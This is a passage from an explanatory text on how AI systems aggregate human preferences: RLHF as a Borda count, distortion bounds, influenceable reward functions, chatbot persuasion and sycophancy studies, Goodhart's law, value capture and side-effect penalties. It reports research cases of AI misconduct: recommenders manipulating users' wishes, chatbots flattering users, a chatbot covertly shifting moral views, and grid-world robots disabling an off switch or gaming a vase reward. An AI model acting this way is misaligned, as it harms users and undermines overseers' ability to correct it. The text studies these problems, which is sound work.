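That agreement is no accident. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that a reward model fitted in this way ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The reason is fairly simple. The best-fitting scores are those for which the model predicts the right total number of wins for every option:

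sum over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over y of the observed rate at which x beats y.

If the model scores the mountains above the city, it predicts that the mountains do better than the city against every opponent, and therefore in total. The predicted totals equal the observed ones, so the mountains must have won more often. The proof requires that the model can give each option its own score. It also requires that all pairs come up equally often, or at least that the developer draws both options in a pair independently from the same list.

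Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red even though a majority's first choice is blue. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, changes the result, because blue then beats red by three to two.

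One could defend red, since two of the five people put blue last and nobody puts red last. The Borda count reflects some of this, but it measures how much better red is than blue by the number of other colours ranked between them, which depends on what is on the list. Listing the coast twice, which changed the winner under the sum-to-one rule, also changes it here. The city beats the coast slightly more often than the mountains do, and counting that advantage twice puts the city narrowly first.

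Developers base their choice of which answers to compare on practical considerations, such as which ones the current model produces. If that choice can change which answer ranks highest, it is part of choosing the measure. An and Du note that RLHF uses the Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

### The discount on confident people

Using choice noise as the shared unit gives Ben three times the influence he would have under the zero-one rule. Pooling then reduces that influence. The average gap between the mountains and the coast is 1.0 on Ana's and Ben's own scores, but only 0.49 on the pooled scores. A choice rate can't rise above 100%, so once Ben picks the mountains nearly every time, a stronger preference for them hardly changes the pooled scores.

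Aouad and colleagues, whose target is the average utility that they base on Harsanyi's theorem, work out who loses influence in this way. They describe each user by a vector β, which records how much the user values each feature of an answer. If the differences in features between the answers in a pair follow a bell curve centred on zero, RLHF recovers a vector proportional to

average over users of w(β) × β, where w(β) = average over pairs of p(1 − p),

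and p is the chance that this user picks the first answer. The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of the user's choice. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.20 for somebody who is 73% consistent and 0.05 for somebody who is 95% consistent. Users who know what they want get less weight than users who are unsure.

RLHF caps the influence of the strongest preferences, much as a passionate voter still has only one vote. As a user's preferences grow stronger, the weight w(β) falls towards zero, but it is multiplied by a vector that grows at the same rate, so the product levels off at a constant. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that in the limit RLHF ignores the users who care most strongly.

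Capping the influence of strong preferences can change which option scores higher. Aouad and colleagues give the example of a population in which 70% mildly prefer a new option to the current one and 30% strongly oppose it. If the mild preference is worth 1 unit and the strong one 3, the average utility of the new option is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. But in the pooled comparisons, people choose the new option at a rate of 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526, so RLHF scores it higher than the current one. If the opponents' utility fell to −100, the average would drop to −29.3, but the choice rate would drop only to 0.512.

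The pooled data don't show this, because a rate of 0.526 would also result if everybody preferred the new option slightly, by 0.10 units. So RLHF can't be blamed for missing information it never received, and any other method that uses only the pooled rates would have the same problem. Whether choosing the new option is a mistake depends on the objective. Someone who believes in majority rule might accept it because it gives 70% of people what they want, while a utilitarian who trusts the figure of 3 units for the minority's preference would not.

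Aouad and colleagues propose a different method, the sign estimator. The usual loss function compares the reward model's predicted probabilities with people's choices. The sign estimator's loss function depends only on whether the model ranks each pair of answers in the same order as the person who chose between them, so training pushes the model toward the majority's ranking of each pair.

Siding with the majority maximises average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that deviations in one direction are as common as equal deviations in the other. Suppose two answers have the same average utility. For every user who prefers the first by some amount, another prefers the second by the same amount, so the pooled rate is 50%. If everybody likes the first answer a little more, the rate rises above 50%, so the majority favours the answer with the higher average.

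Any two people meet this condition, because their average lies halfway between them. The sign estimator ranks the mountains first, the city second and the coast third, matching the order of the sums, and adding a second coastal hotel doesn't change that ranking. The population where 70% mildly favor the new option and 30% strongly oppose it doesn't meet the condition. Because 52.6% is a majority, the sign estimator picks the new option there, as RLHF does.

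Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers, they asked a language model how likely each persona would be to prefer one answer to the other, and derived the persona's utilities from those probabilities. They then drew individual choices at random and trained reward models on them. The sign estimator reduced the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the personas' true average utility from 12% under standard RLHF to 8%, even though the personas' preferences were not symmetric. When they increased the variance of those preferences twelvefold, the sign estimator reduced the share from 18% to 11%.

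This is good evidence that the sign estimator comes closer to the average that Aouad and colleagues set out to find. But the "true" average is also measured in units of choice noise. A persona counts for more if the language model gave more extreme probabilities for it, so the experiment can't show whether consistency is a good measure of how much people care.

### How far from the best average?

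Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly a method can do in the worst case. They define its distortion as

the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve / the average utility that the method achieves,

for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A policy here is a rule for picking answers, possibly at random. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best average, and a distortion of 3 that it can end up with a third of it.

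In this model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user picks x over y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))). Here β is a single number, the same for all users, and is unrelated to the vectors of the sign estimator. It measures how consistently someone with the widest possible range of utilities would choose their best option over their worst. If that person picks the worst option 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

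Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a score to each answer. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats, on average, when users compare their answers. If some answer beats every other one head to head, Nash learning always gives that answer, so it gives the mountains for Ana and Ben, and blue for the five people choosing a colour. If three answers beat one another in a circle by equal margins, it gives each a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning amounts to the maximal lottery, a voting rule from social choice theory.

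When nothing restricts how far training may change the model, Nash learning has a distortion of

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 4.6, Nash learning's distortion, D, is about 2.34, so it always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average. RLHF's distortion is larger than D but at most D squared, or about 5.5.

In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, which makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Suppose there are three answers, and most comparisons in the data are between the third answer and one of the others. The majority love the third answer, like the first a little and have no use for the second, which only a tiny minority love. The first two nearly always lose to the third, but if the minority is the right size, the second loses slightly less often and so scores higher than the first. If the original model almost never gives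 the third answer, the trained model can't give it often either, so training favors the second answer over the first, even though hardly anybody wants it. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in cases like this, while Nash learning's is still D. Their example needs the answers in the data to differ greatly from those the original model gives, and they leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

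No method can do better than D if each user makes only one comparison, however many users there are. The proof uses a population whose choices carry no information. For β = 4.6, suppose 19% of users give plan A a utility of 1 and every other plan 0, while the remaining 81% give A a utility of 0 and every other plan 0.1. The minority nearly always pick A, while the majority pick against it only somewhat more often than not. These effects cancel out, and users are indifferent among the other plans, so every pair of plans splits 50-50. Plan A has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but a method can only guess which plan is A. If each user made several comparisons, a more sophisticated method might detect that the same people keep picking the same plan. RLHF and Nash learning don't use such patterns, so the limit still applies to them.

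In these results, "average utility" is the average of people's Bradley-Terry scores, each divided by β. Gölz and colleagues don't require everybody's utilities to run all the way from 0 to 1, so they aren't using the zero-one rule. With β = 4.6, Ana's best plan is 0.22 above her worst and Ben's is 0.65 above his. The unit is again choice noise, but now with a limit on how consistent anyone's choices can be. Without that limit, the 30% who oppose a new option could lose any amount, and the distortion would have no upper bound.

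A ratio of averages also needs a true zero, which choices between pairs don't provide, so "three times as good" is no more meaningful here than "twice as hot" was for temperatures. If Ana's and Ben's worst plans both have a utility of 0, the mountains average 0.33 and the coast 0.11. Adding 0.3 to every utility changes nobody's choices and keeps all the utilities between 0 and 1, but it cuts the ratio from 3 to about 1.5. The upper bounds hold for either set of numbers, since they cover every population in the model. But a developer who wants to say that users get at least 43% of the best possible value has to decide what it means for an answer to have a utility of 0.

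Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that cleaner data would not solve these problems. They assume unlimited, noise-free comparisons from a labeller who always knows which answer is better, and a model that can't tailor its strategy to every question. For any training method, there are utilities for which the trained model falls short of the best one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available strategies. In their simplest example, one strategy comes second on all three questions, and another comes first on two and last on the third. The Borda count, which scores strategies by their rank on each question, favours the one that comes first twice, but the one that always comes second can have a much higher total utility.

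The city is such a runner-up for Ana and Ben. If neither of them ever made a mistake, Ana would always pick the coast over the city and the city over the mountains, and Ben would always do the opposite. Their choices would split 50-50 on every pair of plans, and the city would look no better than the others, no matter how much each of them liked it. Mistakes were the only evidence in the data of how strong their preferences were, so removing the mistakes leaves just two opposite rankings.

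### When no single score fits

Xing gives a test for whether any set of scores can reproduce a pool of choices. If one can, the log-odds around any cycle of plans add up to zero, because the differences in score cancel. For Ana's and Ben's pooled choices, the log-odds are −0.50 for coast over city, −0.05 for city over mountains and 0.45 for mountains over coast. These add up to −0.10, so no single score per plan fits the pooled choices, even though the model fits Ana's and Ben's choices perfectly when each person is modelled separately.

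Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 32 models. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Sampling noise alone would be expected to produce 2.5%, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A single score per model therefore fits the votes closely but not exactly. Xing warns that pooling voters and questions could itself produce the cycles, as it does for Ana and Ben.

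Xing's own explanation is limited attention. In this model, the log-odds of a choice are

default tendency + attention × true difference in value,

where the true difference is what the person would see after thinking it through. A choice can be hard because two answers are about equally good. It can also be hard because one is much better but the reason is difficult to spot, such as a subtle error in a fluent paragraph. People split roughly 50-50 in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small difference in value.

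If people pay more attention to some pairs than others, the fitted scores can rank the answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. People pick A over B and A over C 52.5% of the time, but B over C 62% of the time, because C's faults are easy to see next to B. B then has the highest average win rate, so it gets the highest score.

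More data of the same kind can't fix this, because any assumption about people's true values can be made to fit the observed choices exactly by assuming suitable default tendencies. Low attention also slows progress, even if we know how low it is, because halving attention roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to establish which option is better. Xing concludes that developers should help people see the differences that matter, instead of just collecting more choices.

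The cycle test can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't prove that the scores measure what people want. If everyone is equally attentive but also has a steady liking for familiar formats, each score is the sum of what they want and that liking, and the scores still pass the test perfectly. The test also misses differences in attention between people. If Ana is a third as attentive as Ben in every choice, her own choices still fit a set of scores, but each score is a third of what it should be, so she loses two thirds of her weight because she was distracted.

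### Measuring strength directly

It is hard to tell from choices alone how strong a preference is, so some researchers look for other evidence, such as response time. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But some people are quicker than others, so response time is also a doubtful unit for comparing the strength of Ana's preferences with Ben's.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing response times only within the same person's answers. It ranks each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest, using only the order of the times, and trains the reward model to predict larger differences in utility for the faster choices. In simulations where response times did reflect strength of preference, the method matched standard reward learning with between 61% and 83% of the data.

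Signals of preference strength worked less well with real annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three of them on a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers had compared pairs of language model answers, with four people judging each pair. They tested the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark. Response times worked poorly, perhaps because they included the time workers spent filling in ratings and written reasons. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Only agreement among the four annotators clearly helped, adding 3.0 points.

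However, agreement is an unreliable measure of how strong preferences are. Four people who all slightly prefer an answer agree completely, while two who love it and two who mildly dislike it are evenly split. Using agreement may well help a reward model predict what most people will choose, which is what its benchmarks measure. But it also trains the model to treat widely shared preferences as strong ones, so someone with an intense but unusual preference loses influence.

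Response times avoid that problem, but they can't compare Ana with Ben. Ranking Ana's choices by speed might show that she feels more strongly about the coast than about the city, and ranking Ben's might show the same about the mountains. Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately leave out comparisons between annotators, because differences in speed between people would mislead the model. Zhao and colleagues think progress will require people to score answers directly, which would at least capture how strongly they feel. But a developer who adds up Ana's and Ben's scores must again assume that an 8 from one means the same as an 8 from the other.

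## Choosing which wishes count when the system can change them

Reward learning starts from choices or ratings, and one person can supply several sets that conflict. Suppose Ben watches short videos in bed. At half past midnight his phone can play another clip or switch off, and its developer wants it to do what Ben wants. The developer could look at any of the following:

| Evidence of what Ben wants | Does it favour another clip? |
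|---|---|
| He keeps watching on nine nights out of ten | Yes |
| In January he asked the phone to get him to sleep by midnight | No |
| When the phone asks him at half past midnight, he taps "keep watching" | Yes |
| The next morning he rates the night 2 out of 10 | No |
| After keeping a sleep diary for a fortnight, he decides that late nights are worth it on Fridays | Only on Fridays |

The first row is a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what somebody chooses. The next three are stated preferences, from before, during and after the event. The last comes close to an idealised preference, which Li (2026) describes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* as what people would want if they were rational and informed.

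An app that maximises viewing time relies on the first row. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, points out that engagement metrics are revealed preferences added up, and acknowledges that this approach has advantages. Choices are detailed, they show what people put first when they can't have everything, and people who aren't introspective or eloquent can still make them. Relying on choices also avoids imposing somebody else's idea of better values. But a company can get people to choose its product by misinforming them, or by making them need it, as when people need a social media account to find a job. Paul Samuelson, who introduced revealed preference in 1938, warned that nothing in his paper touched on the problem of welfare economics.

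Asking Ben also has problems. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people give extra weight to immediate rewards. They plan to wait for a later reward while both options are far off, but change their minds as the earlier one approaches. That would explain why Ben overrides his January instructions without having learned anything new. Wording matters too. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are identical, so Ben might answer "Keep watching?" and "Stay up?" differently.

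Reflection might remove some of these effects, but nobody can observe what a fully rational and informed Ben would want. The developer has to decide how much information and thought is enough, and Ben's view may depend on whether he kept the diary for two weeks or two months.

Edelman proposes to keep using choices but to count only those that express a person's values. An interviewer would ask Ben what he was looking for when he picked up the phone. If he wanted to stop worrying about work, the choice wouldn't count, because scrolling was only a means and he would be just as happy if the worry vanished by itself. If he wanted news from his sister because he thinks keeping up with her is part of being a good brother, the choice would count, because he would want to do that himself rather than leave it to a clone.

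Edelman concedes that this information is harder to verify and takes more introspection to provide. It also seems to leave out too much. One of Edelman's examples is Janet, who takes a miserable job because it is the only way to feed her children. If desperation drove her search, her choice doesn't count as an expression of her values, and Edelman would ask whether she wishes her situation had been different. That is a good question, but she still needs the job until her situation changes.

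More evidence about Ben could fill in the table, but it couldn't establish which row should count. That choice involves a value judgment because it determines whether he gets any sleep.

### A model of wishes that change

So far the phone has only had to read Ben's wishes. It can also change them, for instance by showing him clips that leave him wanting more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. The standard model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change θ as well as the world, and

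R_θ(s, a, s′)

is how a person in cognitive state θ rates the step in which action a turns state s into s′. The same step can therefore have several ratings, and the developer has to choose whose rating to use.

In their main example, a recommender system can show a user conspiracy theories. He would rate the first such video −100. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that the system shows him three of these videos in a row. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which treat the three videos as follows:

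| Objective | Whose rating counts | Three conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | 300 |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave their wishes to develop as they would have without it | Ruled out |
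| Myopic reward | The person at each step, with no planning beyond it | −100 for the first, so the system never starts |
| Privileged reward | A cognitive state that the developer considers correct | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach; all must like the result at least as much as doing nothing | Ruled out |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive to manipulate. It scores everything the system did by the wishes the user ends up with, so if the system changes those wishes, the user's original objection doesn't lower the score. Even a single video is enough to make manipulation worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to change her diet. She ends up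 truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. Standard RLHF resembles this objective because people compare answers after reading them, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

Real-time reward, which resembles what recommender systems do when they maximise total clicks, at least counts the first −100. But that loss occurs only once, and the system collects +100 at every later step, so changing the user yields a net gain from the third video onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for settings with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the best average rating available after the change is higher than any available before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

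This sum also compares one self's −100 with another self's +100, which raises the same problem as adding Ana's utilities to Ben's. Using a different exchange rate between the two selves only postpones the manipulation. If the developer counted the conspiracy theorist's units at 0.4, three videos would total −20 and the system would leave the user alone, but a fourth video would bring the total to +20.

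Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. Clickbait, for example, gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will use it and one that plans further may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Scoring everything by a person's initial wishes removes the system's incentive to replace them with wishes that are easier to satisfy, but it also prevents the person from growing. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie approves of at a time when he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot will encourage that thinking, even if he would have come to question it later. Likewise, a system that starts with a conspiracy theorist will keep him one, and will pull him back if he changes his mind. Asking him again every year might not help, because by then he would repeat the wishes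 that the system has kept in place.

Optimizing for a person's initial reward doesn't even prevent the system from influencing their wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows this wish will push him into the life of a poet. He then rates that life −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps him in it because it still follows his initial wish.

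ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues designed, allows influence only if every version of the person accepts the result. This means nobody is worse off by the standards of any of their possible selves, but often the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing. They reply that this may be a reason to reconsider whether to build the system.

The same numbers fit a different story, in which Ben's phone gets him to take up running. He hates the first run (−100) and loves every run after that (+100). Most people would welcome this influence, but the objectives that rule out the conspiracy videos also rule out the running. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure may not be enough to identify the right objective. Better preference data wouldn't remove the difficulty, because their model already assumes that the system knows every θ and how its actions change θ.

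### How far chatbots move people's wishes

In the model, a system influences a person's wishes if they develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe what would have happened for a single user, but an experiment can approximate it by randomly assigning people to different conditions.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They analysed data from 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. One group talked about personal topics, one about non-personal topics, and one about whatever they liked. Before and after, participants reported whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, for talking about personal issues. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.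 The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal-topics group but hardly changed in the non-personal-topics group (20.2% to 19.0%).

Because the topics were random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the content of the conversations caused the shift. But the answers are self-reports, and people may not act on them.

The shift could be a form of learning. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues found that after talking to an AI for five minutes, people rated it as more supportive than they had expected. But in the longer study, the users whose feelings ChatGPT validated most often were also the most likely to choose AI at the end. They may have discovered something useful or responded to flattery. Whichever it was, the shift counts as a success if a developer scores the assistant by users' wishes on day 28, and as a failure if the developer uses their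 wishes on day 1.

A chatbot can also change people's moral judgements when instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where the chatbot argued for leniency, and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Conversations with a neutral chatbot produced no change, though participants found it no less convincing.

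The sample is small, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The stable average in the neutral condition would be weak evidence against it, since that average started near the middle.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations of up to ten minutes moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a group that saw AI material without interacting. The chatbots neither mentioned values nor argued for anything. The shift was brief, and the extra time to think may have caused part of it. But even a brief shift can matter for measurement if the household assistant learns Ana's values by chatting with her, because it records them just when the chat has moved them.

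*Constructive Alignment* proposes to govern such influence instead of trying to eliminate it. It would allow a person's values to change as long as they remain coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs and protected from manipulation, and the person endorses the change on reflection. These conditions are sensible, but each adds something new to measure. Endorsement is the hardest, because Alice would endorse what her assistant did to her. Shi and colleagues more modestly suggest that an AI could remind people in emotional conversations to talk to other people too.

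### Goodhart's law

Even if Ben's wishes never changed, a system that strongly optimized a measure of them could still fail him. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people use it to control something. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives Strathern's more familiar version from 1997, that a measure of success stops being a good measure once it becomes the target.

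Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. Suppose the phone uses viewing time to measure how much Ben enjoys his evening.

- **Regressional.** The clips with the longest viewing times are partly those he enjoyed and partly those that were playing when he fell asleep.
- **Extremal.** Half an hour of viewing is a sign of a pleasant evening, but five hours isn't.
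- **Causal.** Enjoyment makes Ben watch for longer, but making him watch for longer by hiding the stop button doesn't make him enjoy it.
- **Adversarial.** People who make videos learn to hold back the ending.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest case, in which

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is an error. Choosing the clip with the highest M favours clips with a high G, but also clips with a high ξ. Suppose G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then the expected value of G is half of M. The best of 1,000 clips by M has an M of about 4.6 on average and a G of about 2.3, whereas choosing by G directly would give about 3.2. The measure promises twice what it delivers, but a wider search still finds better clips.

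A developer can correct for this by halving every M. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of the law to beat, though the correction may not lead to a better choice. Here, halving makes the forecast accurate, but the same clip still ranks first because halving adds no information.

The outcome is much worse if the errors are occasionally huge. In a very large collection, the clip with the highest M is then almost certain to be the one with the largest error, and its G is no better than average. If the largest errors also fall on the worst clips, such as those that keep Ben watching because they upset him, the wider the search, the worse G gets. A developer therefore can't judge from the average error whether a measure is safe to optimise. That depends on rare, extreme errors, which a test on ordinary clips is unlikely to include. The same paper simulates a recommender whose suggestions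 change the user's preferences, and finds that the damaging form of the law can appear even in that very simple setting.

User approval may well have this problem as a measure. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots and choose the one they would most like to continue with. One chatbot agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. People chose the agreeable chatbot 54.6% of the time. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

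In a separate trial, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots for three weeks or used none. Those with the agreeable chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the measure was exploratory. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a model on people's choices, so this isn't a case of over-optimisation. But a developer who rewarded the chatbot people wanted to keep using would select for the agreeable one, and the reward would not include the effect on their real social interactions.

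### When people adopt the measure as their goal

Goodhart's law describes how a measure stops tracking a given goal, while the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes people who adopt the measure as their goal. A relative of Nguyen's went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore step-counting Fitbits. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

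Value capture has three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer an explicit and usually simplified version of those values, often a number. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning without being altered to fit them. Someone who uses a step count to get fitter, but sometimes asks whether they feel any better, is not captured, because they still judge the count by their own idea of health.

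Nguyen's best-documented case is the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Many schools dropped distinctive missions, such as serving a local community, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings. Administrators could do this without changing their own values, so Nguyen attributes it to perverse incentives. Many prospective students, by contrast, came to want the highest-ranked school that would take them, and no longer worked out what they wanted from a legal education.

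People often choose this willingly, so it is not obvious what is wrong with it. Nguyen mainly argues that values work better when people adjust them to their own lives. As a new rock climber, Nguyen was miserable trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale, but flourished after switching to looking for elegant climbs. An institution's metric is hard to adjust in this way because it has to mean the same thing everywhere. The hide, an old English unit of land, was the amount needed to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only people with local knowledge could apply it. A distant administrator needs a unit like the acre, which is the same size however fertile the land is.

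Value capture also differs from an adaptive preference, which is a wish someone has adjusted to fit limited circumstances. Li notes that such preferences may not reflect what people would ideally want. Suppose the household assistant scores every trip out of ten, based on what Ana and Ben report. If it learns to ask them just after a good dinner, the score rises but the holidays don't improve, which is an example of Goodhart's law. If Ana never gets to go to the coast and eventually tells herself she doesn't like sand, she has an adaptive preference. If the couple start choosing trips to beat their highest score, that is value capture, even though every holiday is still open to them.

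In the first case, the developer could find the fault by asking Ana and Ben about their holidays at another time. In the other two cases, Ana and Ben would sincerely report that they got what they wanted. Comparing the measure with their present wishes would not reveal the fault, because the wishes themselves have changed.

Clear measures also have advantages, and Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. People buy Fitbits because they struggle to exercise, and the step count gets them walking. Groups need explicit targets even more. When Nguyen's colleagues in the humanities wanted to defend their departments, they settled on targets of 5% more academic posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have liked to include creativity, but a changing group of representatives couldn't have tracked it over the years. Nguyen calls it "value swamping"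 when a shared target comes to dominate the values of the people who helped set it.

Nguyen thinks this loss is worth accepting for goals such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population, which depend on many people pursuing the same target. The benefits of a common standard for fitness, music or family life are less clear. Nguyen therefore recommends "value federalism", in which people share some values on a large scale and keep others local or personal.

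An exact holiday budget is useful to Ana and Ben because they both have to keep to it. A score out of ten is much less useful to them, particularly if the assistant calculates it the same way for millions of households. The developer could ask them for a number where they need to coordinate and let them describe the rest in words, but would then have less to optimise.

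## Protecting people's options instead of measuring their wishes

A household assistant could keep Ana and Ben's options as open as possible instead of asking what they want. If it books a refundable room near a railway station, they can still go to the beach, the old town or home, and the assistant doesn't need to know which they prefer. It also has less reason to steer them towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. But it needs a number for how much each plan leaves open, so somebody still has to decide what counts as an option and how much weight each one gets.

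### Penalties for side effects

Around 2018, AI safety researchers turned to measures of this kind to stop systems from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. A robot that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase if its reward function doesn't mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for disturbing the world:

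total reward = r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. Ideally, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot saves by breaking the vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

The designer has to choose a baseline:

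| Baseline | The robot compares the world with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot began | It prevents changes that others want |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | It ignores harm that doing nothing would also cause |

Krakovna and colleagues show the first problem in a grid world, a toy environment made of squares. A robot must cross a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so with the starting state as the baseline, the robot takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. With only the baseline changed to inaction, the robot leaves the dish alone.

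In another grid world, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the inaction baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the robot takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt to break. The stepwise inaction baseline prevents this because the penalty applies to each action only once. However, if the robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing at the next bend, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling it.

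These tests can't establish which baseline is right without a view about which changes are welcome. Krakovna and colleagues scored each run with a performance function that the robot never sees. It represents what the designer really wants, including that the customer gets to eat. If the fish had gone off, taking the dish away would have been right.

The designer also has to choose d. One candidate is how hard it is to get back to the baseline, but this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, whether the robot has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead asks how many other states have become harder to reach:

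d(s; s′) = (1/N) × sum over states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

N is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x, from 0 if it can't get there to 1 if it is already there. In a third grid world, a box blocks the robot's way. Pushing the box into a corner is quicker, but nobody can get it out again. The robot did this with the simpler measure, but with relative reachability it took the longer route and pushed the box aside.

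Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action a in state s by

sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the most the robot could still earn under auxiliary reward function i. They then rescale the penalty and subtract it from the reward for the task. They generated the auxiliary functions at random, and in one grid world five were enough to make the robot avoid a side effect that none of them described. Breaking something irreversibly gets in the way of many different goals, so a handful of arbitrary goals can protect one that the designer forgot.

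The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that disables its off switch becomes able to do more than it could if people had switched it off. When Turner and colleagues penalised only losses, the robot disabled the switch. When they penalised both, a robot that planned several steps ahead left the switch alone. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising all change can stop a robot from making improvements that people want. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight of the penalty during use to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur, though somebody still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

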